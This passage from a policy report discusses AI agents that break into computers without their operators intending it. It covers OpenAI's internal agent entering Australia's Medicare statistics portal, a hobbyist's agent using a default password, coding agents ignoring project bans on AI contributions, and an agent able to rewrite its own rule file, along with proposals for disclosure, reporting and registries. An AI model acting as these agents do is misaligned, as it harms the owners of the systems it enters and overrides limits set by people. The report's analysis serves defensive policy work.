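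This is a partial return to Bugtraq, and the case for it is stronger than it was in 1993. Secrecy helps less when an intruder with the same AI tools can find the same flaw next week. Over 90% of curl's recent reports also fell below the threshold for privacy, so the change removes much secrecy at little risk.

The reports have kept coming since then. On November 5, an Anthropic scanning service that curl had joined sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the service rated one medium and the rest low. By November 14, the team had confirmed five and considered almost all the others ordinary bugs. The next week brought eight new reports, none of them a real vulnerability. On December 5, Stenberg wrote that the scanner had sent another 25 findings. The team had put them off until after its next release, for which 19 vulnerabilities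 were already waiting.

Companies that find flaws in bulk are changing their rules as well. From January 1, 2027, Anthropic will give makers 30 days before it publishes a serious flaw and 45 days for any other, instead of 90. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives two reasons: AI can help write the fix, and a flaw that one model finds is increasingly likely to be found by someone else running another. Anthropic will allow longer for flaws that can't be fixed quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure, and the new deadlines don't apply to findings that no person has reviewed. OpenAI has a five-stage plan that, according to Zorz's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026), lets maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

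The shorter deadlines are well reasoned, but they put more pressure on the people who write the fixes. Anthropic says it will supply patches where possible and agree on a pace before sending a project many findings. It also admits that some serious flaws it reported more than 90 days ago are still unpublished. If Anthropic could not keep to 90 days, a volunteer project may well struggle to keep to 30.

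### When the person reporting did the harm

A person who finds a flaw has information the maker wants, and he can publish it if the maker treats him badly. The synthesiser hobbyist has no such advantage. He can tell the repair firm about its default password, but the rest of his message is a confession, which he gains nothing by publishing. The firm needs to hear at once that something got in and what it took or changed, rather than be given a quiet period to prepare a fix.

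The best-documented case of someone reporting their own agent's break-in involves a company, OpenAI. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. Early on June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of billions of test and training runs. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10.

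OpenAI sent its email about a "security vulnerability" to an address for tip-offs from the public. In it, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had read parts of program files and created a test file on the server. OpenAI also said it had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, and offered a briefing. But both the subject and the address were suited to a helpful stranger who had noticed a flaw. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and took until September 15 to confirm that the vulnerability existed. The prime minister's office and the country's senior cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

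The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to the headline of an article by Kobie (2026). Services Australia was slow too, though only by days. The email came 83 days after the break-in. For up to 54 of those days OpenAI may not have known what its agent had done, but it knew for at least 29. A maker with 90 days to fix a flaw would still have been on time after 83, but it would have spent those days working on the fix. Services Australia couldn't work on the problem, because nobody had told it that there was one.

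A hobbyist could easily take longer to find out about the harm, since he has no security team to review old runs and may never open his logs. A reporting rule could shorten only the time between finding out and telling the victim.

### Who has to report

OpenAI probably broke no reporting law. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, says that laws in California, New York and Illinois require AI developers to report only "critical safety incidents". These are events that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, or in which deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. A break-in at a statistics portal falls far short of this definition. The article also says that OpenAI did not disclose two incidents from May, at a German wiki and at the coding platform RubyGems, until outside researchers uncovered them.

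Paul Ohm raised the same problem at the Senate hearing on September 30. According to 葉, he said existing law does not require AI companies to report when someone hacks their most advanced models or a hostile party uses them. His remark covered only attacks on a model or misuse of it, so it leaves open whether any law requires a report after an agent breaks into a computer.

Every American state requires organisations to tell people if an intruder has obtained certain personal data about them. The European Union's data protection law generally gives organisations 72 hours to notify a regulator. But these duties fall on whoever held the data, which here means the victim of the break-in. If the victim hasn't noticed the break-in, only the operator knows about it, and the operator has no duty to tell anyone.

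New reporting duties are appearing, but none is designed for hobbyists. From September 11, 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to give a first warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in their product. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to create a federal framework for reporting AI incidents, according to a news story on Representative Ted Lieu's website. He and Lieu then proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reports that the act would let the government order leading AI companies to report incidents, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation.

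Roll Call reports that Senator Ashley Moody asked witnesses at the Senate hearing about options for incident reporting, but that most of the subcommittee's other Republicans were more concerned about competition with China. On December 2, members of a House subcommittee suggested that existing law might be enough, according to White's *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*.

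### Why a hobbyist might stay silent

Suppose the hobbyist finds in his logs that his agent has corrupted files on the repair firm's server, costing the firm $12,500. If he says nothing and the firm traces him, he might lose $60,000 in damages and legal fees. If the chance of that is 2%, silence costs him $1,200 on average. Reporting could cost him the full $12,500. On these invented figures, he would save money by reporting only if the chance of being traced were above about 21%. Many people would report anyway because it is the decent thing to do, but some would first ask a lawyer, who would probably advise them to keep quiet.

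Reporting could also reduce the loss. Most of the $12,500 went on finding out what had happened. If the hobbyist's logs cut the investigator's time from 40 hours to five and halved the firm's own staff time, the total would fall to $4,750, just below the $5,000 loss the firm would usually need for a civil claim under the CFAA. But the firm has no reason to trust him and might well pay for the full check anyway.

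Fear of prosecution may matter more than the money. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people only from being compelled to incriminate themselves, so an email that the hobbyist chooses to send is ordinary evidence. It would connect him to the break-in and establish the date from which he knew what his agent was doing. If the agent broke in again, he would be in the same position as the hobbyist who ignored the firm's warning.

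A legal duty to report would compel disclosure, though it might still be constitutional. In *California v. Byers* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring drivers to stop after an accident and give their name and address. Four of the five justices in the majority reasoned that the law applied to all drivers and that most accidents involve no crime. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the court would not let the government punish a gambler for failing to register, because gambling was illegal almost everywhere and registering would have helped convict him.

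A reporting duty for operators of agents could resemble the drivers' law, applying to everyone who runs an agent and requiring only contact details and the address of the computer that the agent entered. The more it required an operator to explain how the agent got past a login page, the closer it would come to the gamblers' law. Either version would be hard to enforce, because nobody else sees a hobbyist learn of the harm from his logs, whereas someone may see a driver leave the scene of an accident.

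### Borrowing from aviation

Aviation has had a similar problem with people who fear punishment for their mistakes. In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

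The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports the next year. NASA has received more than two million reports, and it removes identifying details before it shares what it has learned. A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA finds out some other way. This protection applies only if the mistake was inadvertent and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years. It does not cover crimes or accidents.

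The programme gives pilots a good reason to report because controllers and instruments may well have recorded the mistake. Hobbyists are less likely to be caught, so the same protection would give them less reason to report. The programme also excludes accidents, and the same exclusion here would rule out many important cases, since an agent that has corrupted a firm's files has already done damage. An anonymous summary helps other operators but is little use to the repair firm, which needs to know that it was the one affected.

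A scheme for AI agents would therefore need an intermediary to pass the details to the victim. Belgium's cybersecurity centre already accepts reports from people who have entered systems without permission, and the law protects those people under certain conditions. The centre could fairly easily accept reports from operators whose agents have done the same, though the legislature would have to drop the condition that the person reporting was looking for flaws.

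The protection could be limited to the report itself. Prosecutors would agree not to use it as evidence against the operator, but could still use anything they found independently. The operator would still owe the victim compensation, perhaps no more than the cost of repair. An intruder who broke in on purpose might try to blame his agent, so the protection should cover only reports made before the victim or the police contact the operator. The FAA's five-year rule would also be worth copying, because repeated break-ins by the same operator's agent should not be treated as accidents.

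To earn this protection, the operator should first stop the agent and preserve its logs, which he may be tempted to wipe. His report should give the times of the break-in, the accounts and passwords the agent used, and any files it copied or changed. It should also include the model, the agent software, and his instructions, since other operators may be running the same combination. He should say whether he still has any of the victim's data and let the victim decide whether he should delete or return it. Above all, the first line should say that his agent has broken into the recipient's computer. OpenAI's email included much of this information, but it looked like another tip about a flaw, and it sat in an inbox until the next afternoon's sweep.

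## Hacker ethics and what made people follow them

No law requires a hobbyist to send the repair firm a report like that, so he will probably send it only if he thinks he owes it to the firm. Hackers in the 1980s had definite views about what they owed the owners of the computers they entered, and they had ways of putting pressure on people who ignored those views. Many of those views would suit a hobbyist with an agent, but the pressure is harder to recreate.

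### What the norms said

The best-known version of the hacker ethic comes from *Hackers, Heroes of the Computer Revolution* by the journalist Levy (1984). It summarises the beliefs of students who gathered around the TX-0, an early computer at MIT, in the late 1950s. They were hackers in the older sense of skilled and playful programmers. They believed that access to computers "should be unlimited and total," that all information should be free, and that people should mistrust authority. They also believed that hackers should judge one another by their hacking, whatever their age, race or qualifications. The other two principles are that people can create art and beauty on a computer and that computers can improve lives. Coleman (2012), in *Phreaks, Hackers, and Trolls*, calls this ethic shorthand for a mix of aesthetic and pragmatic imperatives.

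None of the six principles requires hackers to leave other people's property alone. Levy describes a Midnight Requisitioning Committee that took electrical parts from MIT's stores after dark and did not consider it stealing, which he calls "a willful blindness." Communications of the ACM's *When Hackers Were Heroes* points out that the setting was unusual because MIT had enough computers to leave a couple of surplus ones for students to play with. Unlimited access does fairly little harm when the machine is surplus and its users all know one another, but it does more when the machine belongs to a hospital.

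By 1986 "hacker" also meant someone who broke into computers, and The Mentor (1986) spoke for such people in *The Conscience of a Hacker*. The Mentor was Loyd Blankenship, who wrote the essay shortly after he was arrested. His bulletin board later led the Secret Service to Steve Jackson Games. The essay's narrator is a bored, clever schoolboy who discovers a computer and then a bulletin board where he feels he belongs. "My crime is that of curiosity," he writes. The essay still has admirers, and Schneier on Security's *1980s Hacker Manifesto* (2026) marked its fortieth anniversary. But it is a plea for sympathy and has no rule about damage either.

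The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, added two rules to Levy's list in the 1980s: "Don't litter other people's data" and "Make public data available, protect private data." The club's *Hacker Ethics* describes intense discussions after some people in the scene offered their skills to the KGB, and says hackers increasingly thought intrusions did more harm than good. The rule about littering suits hobbyists well because a person can break it without meaning to.

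Some people who broke into computers had similar rules. Denning's *Concerning Hackers Who Break into Computer Systems* reports on discussions with nine hackers aged 17 to 28 and the editor of a hacker magazine. The hackers all said malicious hacking was wrong. They also objected to entering hospital systems, reading confidential information about individuals and committing fraud for profit. One said he began on a new system by disabling the command that deletes files. The hackers were outraged when others caused damage, even by accident or through incompetence. Denning did not claim to have done a scientific study, and people who break the law have a reason to describe themselves as careful.

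### Whether a harmless break-in is wrong

Spafford (1990) argues in *Are Computer Hacker Break-ins Ethical?* that breaking into a computer is almost never justified. Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University who had analysed the Morris worm, thought nobody could judge a break-in by its results because nobody could know them all. He asked instead whether the act would seem sensible and proper if everyone did it. His one clear exception was an emergency, such as breaking in to get medical data that would save a life, though even then he considered the break-in a wrong that prevented a greater one.

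Hackers often argued that they had done no harm. Spafford replied that an administrator can't take an intruder's word for it, since one who had done damage would also say he was "just looking." The administrator has to check everything. Richard Pethia of CERT told Denning that his team seldom saw malicious damage but still advised sites to reload their software from backups and change every password. Hackers answered that owners should have chosen better passwords. Perhaps they should have, but they still had to check their systems after a break-in. Harmlessness is a good reason to punish an intruder less, but it is a poor defence of the break-in. That defence is weaker still for an agent's owner, who knows what happened only from the agent's report and whatever logs he has.

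A second argument was that break-ins improve security. Some of Morris's defenders said he had done everyone a favour. Spafford argued that people would have listened to Morris without the worm, because Morris had reported a bug in a file transfer program the month before he released it, and an official fix was available within weeks. The founding of Bugtraq three years later suggests that Spafford was too optimistic about software makers in general. But Bugtraq's members could publish a flaw without using it on a stranger's computer. The argument supports publishing flaws and paying bounties for them, but not entering a system without permission.

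The argument that hackers broke in to learn was probably strongest in the 1980s, when a teenager might have no other way to use a powerful machine. Hans Huebner, a German hacker known as Pengo, wrote that he couldn't afford a computer while he was at school and didn't want to wait for university, though his involvement with the KGB makes him a less convincing example. Spafford answered that browsing through other people's files teaches little computer science, just as joyriding teaches little mechanical engineering. This understates the value of breaking in, since Goodfellow and others built careers partly on what they learned from it. But cheap computers have since removed most of the need to break in, and a hobbyist whose agent does so overnight learns nothing from it.

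Spafford objected that if all information were free, anyone could read or alter bank balances and medical records. Few hackers wanted that, and Denning's interviewees made an exception for confidential information about individuals. Richard Stallman, who founded the Free Software Foundation, told her that he meant only "generally useful information", which people should be free to copy and adapt. This narrower claim has lasted, and OpenClaw's free code is one product of it. The wiring diagram for a discontinued synthesiser may well be information that ought to be free. That is a reason to ask the manufacturer to publish it, but it doesn't give the hobbyist or his agent a right to the repair firm's copy.

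### What professional bodies said about carelessness

After the worm, several organisations issued statements on ethics. The Internet Activities Board, the committee that oversaw the internet's technical development, called access to the network a privilege in *Ethics and the Internet* (RFC 1087, 1989). It condemned any activity that "purposely" seeks unauthorized access, disrupts the network, wastes its resources, destroys data or compromises privacy.

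The board said it was paraphrasing an advisory panel of the National Science Foundation. But the panel, as quoted in Reynolds (1989), *The Helminthiasis of the Internet*, had condemned activity that does such things "purposefully or through negligence". The board addressed negligence separately and only in "Internet-wide experiments", where it called negligence "both irresponsible and unacceptable." The panel's wording covers a careless hobbyist more clearly, although both versions might cover MJ Rathbun's operator, who called the project a "social experiment".

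A commission at Cornell also judged Morris largely on his carelessness. Meredith (1989), in *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm*, reports that it called the worm "a juvenile act that ignored the clear potential consequences" and found "reckless disregard" of them. It rejected the claim that he had usefully raised awareness, reasoning that society does not excuse burglary for making people think about locks. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Gives Report on Computer Prank* adds that the commission considered the worm neither the creation of a genius nor the act of a criminal, though a jury convicted Morris nine months later.

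The commission partly blamed the people around Morris. Universities and manufacturers disagreed about whether to report flaws, and his "peers and mentors gave no clear guidance." This only partly excuses him. A fuller copy of the article, which comer (1989) posted as *a nice summary of the Cornell report*, adds that Morris had a copy of his department's policy against computer abuse and told nobody at Cornell about the worm. The commission had the impression that computer scientists wanted a punishment that would not permanently damage his career.

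These bodies were stricter about carelessness than the CFAA. A negligent hobbyist behaves unethically by the panel's standard, even if no prosecutor could charge him.

### What made people follow the norms

The MIT hackers cared a great deal about one another's opinion. Levy describes how they competed to write the shortest routine for printing decimal numbers. Fifty instructions seemed to be the limit until a hacker named Jenson posted a 46-instruction version on a bulletin board, and the others stared at it. Everyone whose respect Jenson wanted could read his code and see how good it was.

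Bulletin boards in the 1980s worked similarly, but members could also keep people out. One of Denning's hackers described private boards where "you were judged only by your talent." Experienced members could offer passwords, technical files and advice, and some thought it unethical to give passwords to anyone who might do damage. A newcomer therefore had a practical reason to seem careful. Becoming skilled also took a long time, often in study groups where members specialised and taught one another. By the time a newcomer could do serious damage, he had probably heard what others thought of people who did.

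Brian Harvey, a computer science teacher, compared this to karate, whose students learn a dangerous skill together with the discipline not to abuse it. Between 1979 and 1982 he let students run a large shared computer at a Massachusetts high school. According to Denning, he found that students who could steal passwords were discouraged from doing so because they wanted their colleagues to trust them with "superuser" status, which gives full control of the machine. This was one school, and Harvey was assessing his own programme. But his finding is easy to believe, since behaving well got the students more access than stealing a password would have.

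Harvey also thought age mattered. His *Computer Hacking and Ethics* compares young hackers to defendants in juvenile court, whom the law doesn't expect to have an adult's sense of right and wrong. Andrew, who works in the AI industry, can't use that excuse.

But hackers probably earned respect more reliably through skill than through restraint, and a clever break-in could win admiration too. One hacker told Denning that part of the appeal was "being a folk hero, albeit a minor one." She also quotes Eric Corley, who compared hacking to mountain climbing. He was compiling a list of active voice mailboxes that he wasn't supposed to have, mainly to be the first person to do it. For *Breaking and remaking law and technology* (2016), Dizon interviewed and observed Dutch hackers, both political activists and people who build things in shared workshops. They usually ignored or avoided the law, but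 they would work with the authorities on projects they thought served the public.

The norms also failed in some conspicuous cases. The 414s entered a cancer hospital's computer and deleted billing records, which would have broken at least two of the rules that Denning's hackers described. DW's *Germany's Nice Hackers* (2008) reports that associates of the Chaos Computer Club sold stolen data to the KGB, which the club's spokeswoman later called "an absolute transgression." Morris had spent years among people who cared about computer security, but the risk of losing their good opinion did not stop him. Those of Denning's hackers who had given up illegal activities said they stopped when they took up other work, so finding a job may have curbed illegal hacking as much as the ethic did.

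### What carries over to people with agents

Hackers assumed that a program does what its author told it to do. Peter Samson, one of the MIT group, told Levy that a program, once fixed, is "exactly an image of what you meant." The Mentor wrote that if his computer made a mistake, "it's because I screwed it up." This view of responsibility is admirably strict, but it comes from people who wrote their own instructions, whereas the synthesiser agent's owner did not intend its login.

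Spafford's test is easier to apply. Suppose everyone who wanted a place in a gym class gave an agent their passwords, set no limits and stopped watching. Some strangers would lose their places and some gyms would spend money on investigators, so the practice fails the test even if most agents cause no harm. An agent that was supervised or confined to its owner's files would pass more easily. The old ethic therefore gives a hobbyist sensible guidance, but he may have less reason to follow it, because he didn't need years of practice to get his agent and may have no reputation among other users to lose.

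People who build agents have such reputations. OpenClaw's hundreds of contributors can read and criticise one another's code, and their attitudes matter because the defaults they choose reach users who will never speak to them. Denning's hackers said that accidental damage outraged them, whereas OpenClaw's creator called the gym break-in "pretty fun". Only a place in a gym class was at stake, and hackers in 1990 might have laughed too. But if the best-known person in a community treats a break-in as a good story, newcomers are less likely to worry about causing a break-in themselves.

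Such a community could borrow Harvey's method by giving a new user's agent few permissions and adding more as the user shows he supervises it. OpenClaw's setup guide already advises people to leave the half-hourly runs off until they trust the setup. But each user decides for himself when he trusts it, whereas Harvey's students had to convince one another.

### Rules that open-source projects set for agents

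Open-source projects are the clearest case of a community writing new norms for AI. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) classifies 281 policies on AI contributions, mostly from popular projects on GitHub. Of 92 files devoted entirely to the subject, 84 date from 2026, and about half of the 92 have already changed.

About 83% of the projects' policies permit or encourage the use of AI in code, and 15% forbid it. But 67% require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing and understanding the code, 49% require contributors to disclose AI use, and 43% hold the human contributor accountable. This last rule resembles The Mentor's view of mistakes. It lets a project avoid arguing about what the agent intended, if there is a person to hold accountable.

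The penalties are also familiar. Hora and colleagues counted 188 countermeasures against low-quality AI contributions. Nearly half involved closing proposals aggressively, a fifth involved banning users, and 14% involved banning fully autonomous agents. A few projects publicly name offenders. These penalties work best on people who want to be welcome in the project. A banned operator can open another account, as curl's maintainers found, and shaming has little effect on someone anonymous. Enforcing a rule can also be unpleasant, as Shambaugh found with MJ Rathbun.

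Agents rarely look for such rules. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested four coding agents on 106 real programming tasks from 49 projects. When the relevant rule was in a file that did not load automatically, the agents opened that file in only 12 of 347 runs. Each agent that had broken a rule then received one message naming the rule and asking for a correction. The table gives the range across the four agents.

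| What the project's rule requires | Complied without help | Complied by the end, after one message |
|---|---|---|
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 90–100% |
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 55–97% |
| Leave a critical step to a human | 0% | 0–33% |
| Do not contribute, because AI is banned | 0% | 0–23% |

Agents usually added a step when told to, but they rarely stopped when told to. Putting the exact text of a ban in an automatically loaded file made almost no difference. Three agents never refused, and the fourth refused in 3 of 30 runs. The figures for leaving a step to a human are rough because they come from only nine or ten runs per agent, and newer models may do better. Still, the rules that agents ignored are the ones that matter most for unintended harm. In each case, a user wanted something done, a stranger's rule forbade it, and the agent did it anyway. The synthesiser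 agent did much the same at the login page.

### Instruction files

A hobbyist can write his own rules in the agent's instruction file, as many programmers do for coding agents. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found at least one rule in 98% of projects' instruction sets, and rules about the agent's own behaviour in 79% of projects. But as *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) notes, such a file has no built-in way to confirm that the agent obeyed it, so the hobbyist may not notice when the agent breaks a rule.

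Agents often fail to follow instructions. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked 2,053 instructions against code that agents had submitted to public projects and found average compliance of about 60%. Agents followed some instructions every time and others never. A patient operator could find out which of his everyday rules work, but he would struggle to test a rule such as "ask before logging in anywhere new", which might matter once in a thousand runs. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a finding by McMillan that agents also follow instructions less well as a session goes on.

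Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested one file of rules in situations that tempted agents to use a forbidden route or delete data. Attempts were too rare, with or without the file, to show whether it helped, and Dhuri concluded that it "acted as advice." A separate program that blocked forbidden requests stopped every attempt made while it was running. These were coding agents in small test projects, but a hobbyist's file is also a set of written rules. It is well worth writing because it takes little effort and records what he wanted. He shouldn't rely on it to stop the agent, particularly if the agent can rewrite it, as MJ Rathbun could.

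### Conduct that developers train into models

Since the model chooses the act, the most direct way to apply a norm is to train the model to follow it. This works even for hobbyists who have never joined a community or opened their instruction file. Training can also change a model's behavior a great deal. In Yang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.3-Codex ran the required checks in 4% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 92%. Both OpenAI models ran in the same agent software, so the difference very probably comes from the models. Reminding them of the rule barely changed either figure.

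But GPT-5.5 was no better at leaving alone a project that banned AI contributions. When the researchers told it about the ban and asked it to withdraw, it kept its work in all 30 runs. This may be partly because developers train agents to finish what their users ask for, and withdrawing means disappointing the user for someone else's sake. In its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI tells them to stay within an agreed scope and control side effects, but one of the company's internal agents still broke into Australia's Medicare portal.

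Trained conduct also leaves the choice of norms to a few companies. That has some advantages for the repair firm, which would rather rely on a developer's caution than on every hobbyist's character. But a hobbyist who finds one model too cautious can switch to another, and people with modest skill can retrain an open-weight model to refuse less. The training is therefore most useful with hobbyists like the synthesiser owner, who never wanted a break-in and has no reason to remove the training.

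## Emergency response and the services that can stop an agent

Someone else may have to stop a hobbyist's agent if neither its training nor its instruction file does. The repair firm can change its own password, but the agent could still move on to other firms. To prevent that, the repair firm has to reach the hobbyist or a company that can cut the agent off, perhaps at night and without knowing who the hobbyist is. Computer administrators had a similar problem with the Morris worm in 1988. The United States set up an emergency team in response, and governments around the world later copied it.

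### Whom to call in 1988

The first reports of the worm came at about 9 p.m. on Wednesday, November 2. According to the General Accounting Office's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), users at infected sites did not know whom to tell or how. Nobody had a plan for such an emergency, so people improvised with telephones and fax machines. Many sites disconnected from the internet, often leaving one or two computers online to study the worm and keep in touch with others. This protected their machines but made it harder to receive the fixes that programmers were sending over the same network.

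The fixes came mostly from universities. Programmers posted a patch for the email program on Thursday morning, and by late that night a group at Berkeley had posted patches for the "finger" program. Most sites had removed the worm by Friday evening. Reynolds describes how word spread through an "old boy network" of Unix experts, in which an administrator asked a friend, who either knew the answer or knew whom to ask next. Phrack reported that Gene Spafford also set up an emergency mailing list at Purdue for the administrators of major sites.

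Two days was quick for an improvised response, but it worked best for people who already had contacts to call on. Los Alamos had no Unix expert on site, and its researchers got conflicting advice and struggled to tell which fix was reliable. Manufacturers were slower than the universities, and more than a month later several had reportedly still not supplied patches for the two programs. GAO wanted the president's science adviser to bring together a group of agencies as a "focal point" for internet security.

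The repair firm is in a worse position than Los Alamos was, because it probably has no computer security staff and is unlikely to have a friend at an AI company.

### CERT

Without waiting for GAO, DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, funded a Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) within weeks of the worm. The team was based at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in Pittsburgh and later became the CERT Coordination Center. The National Academies' *Appendix C Emergency Response Teams* explains that CERT was meant to give people access to technical experts around the country and to help them communicate during an emergency. Administrators without personal contacts could now get the kind of help that others got through the old boy network.

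An administrator who found an intruder could call CERT at any hour. Its staff tried to work out how the intruder had got in, helped the administrator close the hole and compared the case with others. They warned any site the intruder had come from or gone on to. If the intruder had exploited a flaw in a product, they reported it to the maker and eventually published an advisory (CERT adopted its 45-day deadline for disclosing flaws only in 2000). CERT kept callers' names confidential and left catching intruders to the police. It could not order anyone to do anything, which probably made people more willing to call.

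The Defense Communications Agency soon set up its own response team for the military's unclassified network, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory started another for the Department of Energy, which had more than 100,000 computers. Several teams formed an international forum, FIRST, in 1990 to share information. Germany, Australia and Japan had teams by the end of the 1990s, the US government opened its own in 2003, and a 2016 European directive required every member state to have one.

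CERT handled six incidents in 1988, 132 in 1989 and 137,529 in 2003. It then stopped publishing the number because automated attacks had become so common that a count of incidents meant little.

### Universities, bulletin boards and abuse desks

While CERT helped victims, the people who supplied access to computers dealt with many of the amateurs. A university could close a student's account, or suspend or expel him. Cornell suspended Morris in 1989, before his trial. Bulletin board operators, who often ran their boards from home, could telephone new members to check who they were before letting them in. If a member caused trouble, the operator could restrict his access or delete his account the same evening.

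In the 1990s commercial internet providers took over much of this role through their abuse desks, the staff who handle complaints about customers. A 1997 technical standard recommended that providers take these complaints at an email address beginning with "abuse@". A victim looked up the intruder's internet address in a public register, found which provider it belonged to and sent that provider an extract from the log. The provider checked which customer had been using the address at the time and warned him or cut him off, though the victim might never learn his name.

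Internet providers' abuse desks did not have to prove intent, because the customer's contract already forbade the conduct. A letter warning a curious teenager's parents that they might lose their internet connection was more proportionate than a felony charge. But the teenager got no hearing, and a provider could drop an innocent customer because that was cheaper than investigating.

Providers also had reason to ignore victims' complaints, since only the customer was paying them. Other networks sometimes applied pressure. In August 1997, volunteers on Usenet, a large system of discussion groups, cancelled messages posted through UUNET, a major provider, until it agreed to do more about spam. The cancellations also affected many UUNET customers who had never sent spam.

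A warning from an abuse desk would work well for the synthesiser hobbyist, who never wanted a break-in and would probably switch the agent off as soon as he heard about it.

### What today's services can see and stop

Four kinds of service can do something about a hobbyist's agent. The table applies to an ordinary setup, in which the agent runs on the hobbyist's own computer or a rented one.

| Service | What it can see | What it can stop |
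|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The instructions sent to its model, the commands the model writes and the results that come back | All use of its models through that account |
| Agent software project | Usually nothing about a particular agent | Unsafe defaults in later versions and malicious add-ons in its own catalogue |
| Hosting company or internet provider | The customer's details and the addresses the computer contacts, but usually not the encrypted contents | The rented computer or the home connection |
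| Platform where the agent acts | The agent's account and what it does there | That account, its posts and its access to the platform |

The model provider has the fullest view of what an agent does, but it can easily misread it. A model that tries a manufacturer's default password might be breaking into a stranger's server or helping its user set up new equipment. The provider may also know little about its customer beyond an email address and a payment card. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Nationality is harder to check than whether an account exists, but the episode suggests that a provider can cut off all its customers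 more easily than it can identify which ones to cut off.

The platform an agent acts on can often respond most easily. If the person who lost a place in Andrew's gym class had complained, the booking company could have restored the place and suspended Andrew's account without knowing which model he used. OpenClaw's developers couldn't have done anything that morning, though they could have changed the defaults for the next version.

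### Following the repair firm's complaint

The repair firm's log shows that someone logged in from an internet address at 3:12 a.m. with the manufacturer's password. The firm looks up which internet provider the address belongs to and writes to that provider's abuse desk. The provider probably won't reveal the customer's name without a court order or subpoena, but it can pass on the complaint. This works even if the hobbyist uses an open-weight model at home, because the login still came over his connection.

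The trail may stop sooner. Some providers put many customers behind one address, so the firm's log would also need a port number to identify the connection. If the hobbyist uses a VPN, a service that relays traffic and hides its source, the register leads to the VPN company, which may keep no records. If he rents a server, the register leads to the hosting company, which can shut the server down within minutes, but the customer may have signed up under a false name.

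The firm could contact the model provider instead, but an ordinary login doesn't show which model chose the password, so the firm would have to ask every large provider to search for the firm's address. One of them might find the session and suspend the account. If the hobbyist switches among several providers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, the agent can continue with another company's model. If he runs an open-weight model at home, no provider has a record of the session.

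An agent that publishes under its own name leaves one more lead, its account on the platform. The platform can close the account quickly, but if the operator registered with a throwaway email address, the victim may not be able to identify them, and Shambaugh still doesn't know who ran MJ Rathbun.

Stopping an agent is therefore easier than finding its operator. A warning or a suspended account can end the break-ins even if the victim never learns who was responsible, whereas a lawsuit or a prosecution requires identifying the operator. Neither route is fast enough if the agent can break into ten firms overnight while the abuse desk is closed.

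### Agent identifiers and logs

An agent identifier would work like a car's number plate. The agent would present a code to each site it visited, and someone would keep a record connecting the code to a person. Some of the technology already exists, such as the Agent2Agent Protocol, which standardises how agents communicate with one another. But Blycha and colleagues point out that current protocols can establish only that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, not who is legally responsible for it. They propose an independent registry that ties each AI system to an identified person or organisation.

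Blycha and colleagues are mainly concerned with businesses, and the registry would reach hobbyists only if many sites refused unregistered agents. Sites may not recognize an agent that operates an ordinary browser, because it can look like a person, as Amazon complained about Comet. People who leave a default password on a server are also unlikely to require agents to be registered.

Logs are useful even without a registry. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, argues that the technology to reliably record why an agent acted does not yet exist. But the repair firm mostly needs to know what the agent did, which is much easier to record.

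An identifier that stayed the same everywhere would let sites combine their records and follow a person from a pharmacy to a dating service. A different code for each site would reduce this risk, particularly if the registry released names only under a court order. But compulsory registration would burden students and volunteers testing their own software, and it would end anonymous use. A general registry is still only a proposal, and US federal law does not require a hobbyist's agent to identify itself.

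### The AI AGENT Act

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Senator Mark Warner released in June 2026, is mainly meant to promote competition, but it would also create a registry of agent providers at the Federal Trade Commission. Online platforms with more than 50 million American customers would have to let people use agents of their choice, through an interface built for agents. The draft counts a person who runs an agent for himself as a provider, so a hobbyist would have to register before his agent could use the interface. Platforms could turn away agents whose providers had not registered.

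This would apply to a hobbyist who shops on Amazon, but it would not help the repair firm or a gym, which are far too small. As Davis Wright Tremaine notes, the bill also doesn't cover agents that work through a user's own browser. It does not specify who should bear the loss when an agent exceeds its permission.

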